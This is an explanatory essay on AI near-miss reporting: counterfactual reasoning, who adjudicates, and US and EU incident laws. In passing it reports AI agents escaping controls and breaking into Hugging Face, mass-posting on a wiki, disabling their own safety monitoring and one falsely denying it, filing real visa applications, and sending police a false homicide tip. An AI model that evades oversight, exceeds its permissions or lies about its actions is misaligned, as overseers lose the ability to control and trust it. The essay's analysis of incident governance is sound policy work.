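# Who should judge whether an AI near miss would have caused harm

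## What a near-miss report claims

In a 2015 report to California, Google said its simulator showed that test drivers had prevented 13 collisions involving its self-driving cars. These are examples of near misses, events that caused no harm, or less than they could have, because of luck or because someone or something intervened. Aviation, nuclear power and the petrochemical industry have gathered reports of such events for decades. Shrishak proposed in 2023 that AI companies do the same, since the existing catalogues of AI incidents relied on media reports. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AI still had no widely adopted system of this kind by July 2026.

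Some rules on reporting AI incidents already depend on what an event might have led to, and the company that built the system usually makes that judgment. Discussing whether it should requires a few terms.

A barrier is anything that can stop an event from causing harm, such as a software safeguard, a person who steps in or a technical limit. The psychologist James Reason pictured barriers as slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random, and that harm follows when they line up. Some fields use the word "barrier" more narrowly. *Implementation of Incident Learning in the Safety and Quality Management of Radiotherapy* counts only process steps whose primary function is to stop errors, which excludes a colleague who happens to notice something odd.

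A counterfactual judgement is a judgement about what would have happened if one stated feature of an event had been different, for instance if a safeguard had been off. The adjudicator is the person, body or procedure whose classification of an event is final unless someone overturns it. A reporting threshold is the test in a law or policy for whether a company must report an event.

Writers disagree about whether luck belongs in the definition of a near miss. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), a report on American health care, includes events in which harm was avoided through "chance, prevention, or mitigation". Others reserve the term for errors that somebody caught. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* describes a more basic problem with the World Health Organization's scheme, which cannot separate incidents that carried no risk from those that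 a timely intervention stopped. The patient is unharmed in both cases, so telling them apart requires a counterfactual judgement.

### Three claims in one report

Suppose a developer reports that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, tried to upload customer files to a public website, but a network filter blocked the upload. The developer calls the incident minor. This report contains three claims. The first is a factual claim about what the agent and the filter did, which good logs can settle. The second is a counterfactual claim that the files would have reached the website without the filter. This may be false, because the website might have rejected the files, or the agent might have checked its instructions and given up. The third, implied by the word "minor", is a severity claim about how bad the leak would have been. That depends on what was in the files, who would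 have found them and how quickly somebody would have taken them down.

A report can be right on one of these and wrong on another. "Minor" is especially ambiguous, because it can mean that harm was unlikely or that it would have been slight, and the two don't always go together. In a study of medication errors that the Institute of Medicine cites, modest overdoses were more likely to end in harm than massive ones, because staff were more likely to give them. A reviewer who ranks intercepted errors by the size of the dose will put the massive overdoses first, while one who ranks them by how close the patient came to receiving the drug may well put the modest ones first, and both could defend their list as a ranking by seriousness.

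Definitions also differ in how strong a counterfactual claim they require. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, a review by Barach and Small (2000), requires a near miss to be indistinguishable from a harmful event in everything except its outcome, which would exclude many events that meet the OECD's definition.

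### Why safety fields collect near misses

Near misses are far more common than accidents. Barach and Small put the ratio at between 3 and 300 to one, and the Institute of Medicine at between 7 and 100 to one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. These ratios deserve some caution because a looser definition of a near miss produces a higher ratio, and Barach and Small found no fixed definition of the basic terms across the reporting systems they reviewed. Even so, a single hospital department rarely has a catastrophe to learn from, but it may see enough near misses to find a pattern.

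Near misses also contain information that accidents lack. In the model the Institute of Medicine uses, an initial failure creates a dangerous situation, the official defences prove inadequate, and a further layer of recovery, mostly human and informal, either catches the problem or does not. An accident report describes the barriers that failed, while a near-miss report can show which one held, often one that nobody designed, such as a nurse who notices that a pill looks wrong. Aviation has made the most use of this information. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots and others, held over 500,000 reports when Barach and Small wrote and has since passed two million. Engineers and regulators have used such data to redesign aircraft, airports and pilot training.

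Near-miss reporting assumes that many near misses usually precede a major harmful event and that the two have the same causes. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, states both premises. The evidence for shared causes is weaker than the field's confidence suggests. The Institute of Medicine warned in 2004 that health care had mostly anecdotal evidence for this. Railway research had found broadly similar patterns of failure in near misses and accidents, and the medication study found similar underlying causes but somewhat different characteristics. Using AI near misses to predict AI accidents also assumes that the two share causes.

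### Why nobody can observe what would have happened

The statistician Paul Holland gave the difficulty its usual name. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, takes a single unit *u*, which might be a patient, a classroom or a light bulb, and two conditions, *t* and *c*. The unit has one outcome under each, Y(u, t) and Y(u, c), and the effect of *t* relative to *c* is the difference:

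Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

The "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" is that no one can observe the outcomes of the same unit under two different conditions. In a near miss, the unit is the event, and the conditions are having the barrier in place and not having it. The record shows no harm with the barrier in place. The report claims there would have been harm without it, an outcome that even a complete log does not contain.

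Holland described two ways around the problem, each of which relies on assumptions that nobody can test. One is to assume that the unit is stable, so that a later trial can stand in for the trial that never happened. A person who flicks a light switch can reasonably feel sure what would have happened had they left it alone, unless the light had already been going on and off by itself. The other way is to give up on the individual case and estimate an average over many.

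An average is a poor basis for deciding whether an event meets a reporting threshold. Suppose a developer repeats an event 100 times with the safeguard off, and harm follows in 30 of the runs. If the test conditions are realistic, 30% is a fair estimate for events of that type. But the threshold may concern one particular event, and nobody can tell from the estimate whether that event would have caused harm. Somebody also has to decide whether 30% is enough to say that harm "would have" occurred.

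Simulation has a related limit. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) considers simulated replicas of individuals, which an analyst can run under both conditions but can check against reality only under the one that occurred. If the simulator's error there is at most ε, Laudy writes the bound on its error under the other condition as ε + δ, where δ is a penalty for extrapolating. The size of δ is an assumption that "can fail silently". It should be small when the two conditions are similar and the test data include some of both, but it may be large when the data cover only one. Data on near misses will often cover only one, because a company that keeps its safeguards on, as it should, has few records of what its systems do without them.

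Some checks on the simulator are still possible. Laudy suggests running it under two conditions known to give the same results; if its outputs differ, something is wrong with it. Such tests cannot confirm a particular counterfactual, so confidence in a near-miss judgement has to come largely from how somebody reached it.

### The developer as judge

There is a good case for leaving the judgement with the developer. Sidhu and colleagues found that regulations and standards typically make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy an AI system mainly responsible for monitoring it. These organisations monitor with the operational data they hold. Judging the blocked upload requires the agent's record of actions, its permissions, the filter's settings and probably the means to run the model again. The developer has all of this and employs people who understand it.

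It can also move fast, which matters when some legal deadlines are as short as 24 hours. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a disclosure process that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September 2026. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. The company publishes a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, take longer. An outside panel that first had to negotiate access to the logs would struggle to work as quickly.

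People who expect a fine tend not to volunteer information, and Wei and Heim report a consensus in the literature that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. An outside judge with enforcement powers might therefore reach stricter verdicts but receive fewer reports.

The developer, however, has something to lose from a serious classification. Barach and Small list litigation, sanctions, bad publicity and lost revenue among the things that discourage organisations from reporting. They also list the attitude that "they can't understand our problems anyway", which is a less flattering version of the argument from expertise.

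Data breach law offers an example. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, reasonably assuming that a thief could not read the data. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari which found that companies then also failed to report breaches in which the thief had taken the encryption key, so encryption no longer protected the data. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

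This conflict of interest is worse for near misses than for accidents, because an accident usually harms someone who can contradict the company's account. If the company wrongly files a near miss as harmless, there may be nobody outside the company who knows that anything happened.

A developer that holds the logs may still not have noticed what is in them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their controls during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had previously gone undiscovered or undisclosed. The public had therefore been unable to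 judge those incidents.

The developer's advantages also vary by claim, and are greatest for the factual one. They are considerable for the counterfactual claim, where the developer has the best tools but also the most room to make assumptions that suit it. They are often slight for the severity claim, because the people whose files nearly leaked may know far better than the developer how much a leak would have harmed them.

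### Four properties of a sound arrangement

Whether the adjudicator is a developer, a panel or a public authority, the arrangement can be judged by four properties: access to evidence, independence, reproducibility and openness to challenge. These can conflict. For example, an outsider is usually more independent but has less access to evidence.

Access to evidence means that the adjudicator, and anyone who checks the adjudicator's work, can see the records and run the tests needed for the judgement. This access was missing in what OpenAI now calls the "wiki incident". OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, and the company had not told the public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers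 and had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Their account therefore depended on a record that a third party happened to have kept. OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

An adjudicator is independent if it neither gains nor loses from the answer. Car manufacturers under investigation by the US road safety regulator denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. According to Wei and Heim, one of them later issued a voluntary recall for exactly the issues the regulator had identified. A body that isn't a regulator can also be independent. NASA runs the aviation reporting system, and pilots trust it partly because NASA has no power over airlines.

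An arrangement is reproducible if a second competent judge, given the same evidence, would classify the event the same way. In the hospital interviews in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, staff define near misses differently. One nurse had learned that picking up the wrong intravenous fluid and putting it back counts as a near miss and calls for a report, though "we would drown in paperwork" if everyone complied. Another account in the study gives the opposite rule, that an error is not a near miss if staff had a chance to fix it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, hosts several classification schemes side by side because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Such disagreement is tolerable in a catalogue, but if a reporting threshold allows it, the duty to report will depend on who was on shift.

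Openness to challenge means that someone who disagrees with a classification can contest it before a person or body with the power to change it. If reviewers decide against disclosing an incident, OpenAI employees who disagree can appeal to senior leadership. Fried and Sabin describe no way for anyone outside the company to appeal, so the final decision rests with the people responsible for the company's reputation and revenue. Employees who appeal also have few fixed criteria to cite, since OpenAI says it still wants to develop more objective criteria for disclosure.

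## Who decides under current AI reporting rules

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that require developers of advanced AI to report serious incidents. Under each law, the developer first decides whether an event is reportable. If it decides that the event isn't, officials may never hear of it. Most of the tests for reporting depend on harm that has already happened, so developers seldom have to judge whether an event would have caused harm, and most near misses don't have to be reported.

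### California's four kinds of incident

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

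Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

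A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

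The first three kinds of event all require harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer normally has nothing to report. The line is somewhat arbitrary, since the whistleblower section of the same law has its own list, which includes thefts of weights that cause only property damage.

Deception is the exception, because the decision to report it depends on a counterfactual judgement. Suppose an agent edits the log that its developer uses to monitor it, and an engineer notices within the hour and nobody is harmed. The developer has to judge what the agent might have gone on to do if the engineer had missed the edit, and how much this raises the chance of a disaster on the scale the law describes. The law doesn't explain how large an increase is "material", or what to compare it with. Developers acting in good faith could therefore reach different decisions.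 One that thinks its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe can dismiss almost any deception on this test, while another might report the same edit as evidence of how the model would behave with more access.

The exclusion for evaluations also needs interpretation, because it depends on which behaviour the designers of a test meant to elicit.

State officials see very little of the evidence. A report has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send, and may review those from members of the public. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to preserve or hand over incident logs, and the office has no stated procedure for reclassifying an incident. If a large developer, one with revenue above $500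 million, fails to report, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a court would then decide whether the event qualified. But the attorney general first has to find out about the failure. SB 53 protects employees who manage these risks from retaliation if they tell the attorney general that they have reasonable cause to believe their company broke the law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

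### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amendment that produced its final form on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the amendment aligned several key definitions with California's, so the four kinds of incident are much the same in both states. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also included a near-miss test, which was removed during negotiations. It covered certain events, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

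The more useful difference from California is when the deadline starts to run. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it has finished deciding whether the event qualifies. Under Section 1422 of New York's General Business Law (2026), the developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. An outsider can therefore ask later what the developer knew and when, regardless of what the developer concluded at the time. This standard works well for a death or an injury but less well for deception, where the developer must have reason to believe that the risk of catastrophe has changed.

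A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will review the reports. It can also make rules, including ones that require more information after an incident, so it could ask for better evidence than the short statement California requires. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in early July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect in January 2027. It covers the same four kinds of incident and sets the same penalties, but its 72-hour reporting period starts only at the point of reasonable belief. Reports go directly to the attorney general, the official who can sue, as well as to the state's emergency management agency.

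Illinois is also the first American state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. From 2028 the auditor will have access to all reasonably necessary materials, may have no financial interest in the developer, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The act ties the audit only to the section on the developer's safety framework, although Latham & Watkins describe it as an audit of compliance with the whole act. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. Because the framework must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, an auditor can check whether the company followed its own procedure, but nothing requires the auditor to reassess an event that the company dismissed.

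All three states may let developers report under an equivalent federal rule instead, if state officials designate one. Officials currently have little to designate. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI set up a review process for new models, but it is voluntary.

### The European definition

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is far lower than California's, since one death is enough and property damage need not approach $1 billion. But the harm must have occurred. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) is meant to align incident monitoring with the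 OECD's framework wherever possible, but the reporting duty has no equivalent to the OECD's category of hazards.

The definition applies to two separate reporting duties. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment, and requires reports to national market surveillance authorities. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires reports to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The draft guidance covers only Article 73.

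Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the timetable in July with a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the law postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices until August 2028. It is unclear whether the Article 73 reporting duty was also postponed, but it probably means little until the other rules for high-risk systems apply. The obligations for general-purpose models were not postponed. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the office will see reports about both the model and the products built on it.

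A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out the reporting details for general-purpose models. Developers that sign it agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They don't have to report a near miss on its own, but when they report a serious incident, they should include related patterns from their monitoring, which may include data on near misses.

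European developers still have to make counterfactual judgements. Article 73 requires a report once the provider has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Establishing a causal link means judging that the harm would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the system. Unlike near misses, though, these cases involve actual harm that investigators can examine.

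| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Test the developer applies | Time to report | Who can contest its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Harm, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | Attorney general, in court |
| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Nearly the same | 72 hours | Attorney general |
| Illinois | Applies from January 2027, audits from 2028 | The same | 72 hours | Attorney general, in court |
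| EU, Article 73 | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Harm that the system led to | 15 days at most | National authorities or the AI Office |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | In force | Harm that the model led to | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office |

### The Hugging Face break-in

These rules had their first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The break-in did some harm, so it was a near miss only in the wider sense. Intruders with other aims could have done much more harm, because many companies download and run the models that Hugging Face hosts.

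California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is unsurprising given the law's wording. Two of its four kinds of incident require death or bodily injury, and there is no sign of either. The break-in was a cyberattack by a model, which is a type of event that can count as a catastrophic risk under the law, but there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

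The deception category leaves more room for argument. The exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, which isn't obviously the same as being "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. Somebody would then have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had merely acted where nobody was monitoring them, and whether their behaviour showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, which requires a counterfactual judgement. To conclude that the threshold was not met, officials must have resolved at least one of these three debatable points in OpenAI's favour.

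An event can evidently fall below the reporting threshold and still be serious enough for the state to sue. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Few people defended the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required reports of certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. OpenAI itself asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

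OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the act required a report even in this case. They can reach different conclusions because the act requires a report only for serious harm, and it is hard to say how serious an intrusion is when the intruders take and break little. If Hugging Face's defences had stopped the agents at the last step, the case for a mandatory report would have been even weaker, although the agents would have behaved the same way.

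Even after a developer reports an incident, the EU rules require neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, as Zaheed Kara points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief. The Commission can ask its own questions, and by late November it was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

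### What companies choose to publish

According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures and companies that rogue agents had breached. Mandatory reports were not the source, and they could hardly have been, because all three state laws exempt them from public records requests. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

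OpenAI's disclosures are therefore an important source, but the company selects them. Fortune, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Each had passed through the internal review that OpenAI announced in September. The cases show what kinds of misbehaviour occur but not how often, because the count depends on what employees notice and what reviewers let through. A rise in the number of cases could mean that agents are misbehaving more often or that staff are noticing more of the misbehaviour.

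Two further cases, which OpenAI described on 20 October, show that the duty to report can depend on how a company grades an incident. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Such behaviour seems to fit SB 53's deception category closely. If it was benign, however, it may show no increase in catastrophic risk and need no report, but if the agent was trying to avoid oversight, the argument for a report is strong. The logs are compatible with both readings, and OpenAI, which has to choose between them, admits that it doesn't know which is right. Because reports to the state are confidential, the public cannot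 check whether OpenAI filed one.

### Whether to make near-miss reports mandatory

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the AI industry's main argument for narrow rules two months before the break-in, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The brief distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, a continuing exchange that depends on trust. The Forum recommends that mandatory reports cover precisely defined events tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. In its view, near misses and other early warnings may still matter for safety, but voluntary sharing generally suits them better.

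This is mainly because broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones, and vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes the data hard to compare. The Forum also worries that companies will tell their competitors less about strange events if doing so can create a legal duty to report them.

The concern about volume is reasonable, because other industries record many near misses for every accident, but the proposed alternative is weaker. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as offensive hacking and model autonomy. The Forum reports that the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details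 of its implementation and use unclear. So far the Forum has piloted the sharing only among its own members, and it is still exploring how to include governments. A developer also will not share an event that it wrongly judges harmless.

By contrast, the first of GovAI's seven recommendations is to include near misses in mandatory reporting, and the second is to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. State laws already cover some internal incidents, but only if they meet the same high threshold. If lawmakers adopted only these two recommendations, developers would have to judge whether an incident would have caused harm much more often, with the same conflict of interest.

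Two of the other recommendations would make those judgements easier to check. One is for rules that specify which data developers must preserve, since the evidence may otherwise no longer exist when someone reviews the case. The other is for more reliable ways to trace actions back to the agent that took them. Without these, a victim may not know whose agent was responsible, and the agent's developer may not know that it has anything to classify.

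GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The developer would then no longer be the final judge in the cases that matter most, but someone would still have to decide which near misses are "sufficiently serious". If the developer alone decides, outside investigators will see only the events it already considers important.

GovAI and the Forum largely agree that fear of punishment discourages companies from reporting near misses. The Forum would keep near misses in voluntary channels so that companies will talk about them. GovAI would make reports mandatory and pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Its final recommendation is to require developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up checks and shared lessons. The safe harbor seems better because it makes reporting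 less risky for developers without letting them decide whether to disclose the event. It would need limits so that a company could not gain immunity for serious negligence by reporting it quickly.

The Forum's warning about deadlines applies to either approach. Requiring a finished analysis by a short deadline will produce unreliable reports, and 72 hours is not long to work out what an agent would have done without a barrier. The state laws partly address this by letting developers amend their reports. A near-miss rule could go further by requiring only the facts at first, and the counterfactual judgement after somebody has tested it.

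Singer, Bateman and colleagues instead defend the basic design of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The law trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and decide how officials should triage it. Triage matters because an official who sorts reports by their summaries will largely repeat the developer's own grading.

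Verification also requires expertise that few people have. For example, since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which reviews the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. There is nothing improper in this, but a state that wants reviewers who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them will have few candidates.

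More expertise won't help much if the test is unclear. The Forum is right that a reporting duty needs definitions "specific enough to be consistently applied". "Materially increased catastrophic risk" doesn't meet that standard, and neither would a new duty to report anything that "could have" caused harm.

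## Stating the counterfactual question precisely

In October 2026, three American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance uses the term "control incident" when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines its operator's limits on it. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

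A company can often recognise a control incident from its own logs, because the definition applies whether or not the agent affected anyone outside the company. The near-miss definition is harder to apply, because almost any event would have been dangerous if enough had been different. A developer first has to know which difference to imagine. The phrase "would have caused harm" also leaves this unspecified, so two engineers who agree on every fact about an event can give opposite answers because they imagined different changes.

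### Five choices

In the earlier example of the network filter that blocked an agent's upload of customer files, nobody can say whether the upload would have caused harm without making five choices:

- Which barrier to take away. It could be the network filter, the website's own limits on who may post, or the engineer who would have read the alert.
- What to keep as it was. The agent presumably keeps the same instructions and the same files. It is less obvious whether a second filter, which had nothing to do on the day, should stay idle or do its job.
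- How other people and systems respond. A moderator might delete the files within minutes, or a search engine might index them first.
- How far ahead to look. If there is a 10% chance each day that a stranger downloads the files, harm is unlikely on the first day, but the chance reaches 52% within a week.
- What probability counts as "would". A civil court usually looks for something more likely than not, while a safety engineer may worry about one chance in ten.

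A developer that wants a particular answer can often get it by adjusting one of these choices, without misstating any facts. Rules should settle as many of these choices as possible before an event happens. Some rules change the question instead. For example, American medical-device manufacturers must judge whether a malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

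### Twenty visa forms

A disclosure by Anthropic in October 2026 shows how much depends on the choice of barrier. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several things its models should not have done, including submitting "a sensitive form on a real website". The company did not name the organisations involved, but a State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that a model under test had filed 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August.

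The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When it couldn't use the practice copy, it found the real one. According to Hoefer, the applications were incomplete. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that all 20 applications were still unprocessed when Anthropic's reviewers found them.

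The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that disclosing incidents immediately was "not optional" for companies, but Curi and colleagues point out that its statement left the penalties unclear.

Anthropic said that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". That may well be right as a description of what happened, but whether the visa forms were a near miss is a separate question. The reasoning below is only an illustration, based on guesses about how the department handles such forms.

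Suppose first that nobody at Anthropic had reviewed the model's transcripts. There would probably have been no harm, at least for some time. When the company discovered the incidents in late September, the May application had sat unprocessed for about four months, and there is no sign that an official was about to pick it up.

Suppose instead that the model had filled in every field. The applications would have looked ordinary, and staff might have spent time on them or created records for people who don't exist. But applicants normally have to pay a fee and attend an interview, so a visa would have been very unlikely. In this version, the event came fairly close to causing slight harm.

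Anyone who removes enough barriers from the counterfactual can make almost any event look like a near catastrophe. For example, if the department had also had no fee, no interview and no other checks, the model might have obtained 20 visas for fictitious people. That would be serious, but no visa office works this way.

The same facts therefore support verdicts of no harm, slight harm and serious harm. The version with complete forms seems the most useful, because another model might well fill in every field, whereas the fee and the interview will still be there. A reporting rule could apply the same principle generally, and have developers judge what would have happened if the event had not been stopped by luck or by a safeguard that might not work again.

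The other choices can matter just as much. In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Police marked it as spam and did not investigate, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026). Whether the tip would have led detectives to an innocent person if it had not been marked as spam depends on how they handle tips that look genuine. It is the police who know this, so Anthropic could not answer the question from its own logs.

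### Pearl's three steps

Once the question is stated precisely, the standard way to answer it has three steps, set out by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: infer the background conditions from the record, change one feature, and predict what follows.

A counterfactual judgement differs from an ordinary forecast because it uses evidence of what happened to infer the conditions at the time. If half of all public websites accepted files from strangers, someone who knew nothing else would estimate at most a 50% chance that the blocked upload would have leaked the files. But if the log shows that the agent had posted a small test file to the same website a minute earlier, the website evidently accepted files from the agent, and the chance is much higher.

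The analyst next switches the filter off in the model and leaves everything else that led up to the upload unchanged. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) describes this as deleting the equation that normally determines a variable and setting the variable to a constant. The analyst then predicts the outcome from the altered model, using the background conditions that the record supports. This differs from looking up past occasions when the filter was off. Engineers may have switched it off because those tasks were harmless, in which case a low rate of leaks would reflect the tasks and be weak evidence about the filter.

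For the visa forms, even the inference is uncertain. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that either the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. A more reliable test page might have kept the model away from the real website if the page failed to load, but might have made no difference if the model closed it. Anyone predicting what the model would have done next should know which happened, or work out the answer for both.

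Pearl's method also assumes that the background conditions would have stayed the same. Tian and Pearl find this reasonable for physical systems and for a patient's susceptibility to a drug, but less so for economies, where new shocks keep arriving. AI agents are somewhere in between. A model's weights don't change during a task, but its output is usually partly random, and the websites it visits may change from hour to hour. So the answer will usually be a probability.

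### The probability of sufficiency

Tian and Pearl define two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The probability of necessity applies after an accident: given that the safeguard was off and harm occurred, it is the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the harm. The probability of sufficiency, or PS, applies to a near miss. Given that the safeguard was present and no harm occurred, it is the chance that harm would have occurred without it:

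PS = P(harm if the safeguard had been absent | safeguard present, no harm)

Suppose a developer has records of many comparable events. Harm followed in 30% of those without the safeguard and in 10% of those with it, and the developer assigned the safeguard independently of risk, for instance by tossing a coin. If *p* is the rate of harm without the safeguard and *q* the rate with it, the bounds are:

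(p − q) / (1 − q) ≤ PS ≤ p / (1 − q)

This version of the formula works if *p* is at least *q* and their sum is at most 1. Here the lower bound is 0.2/0.9, or 22%, and the upper bound is 0.3/0.9, or 33%.

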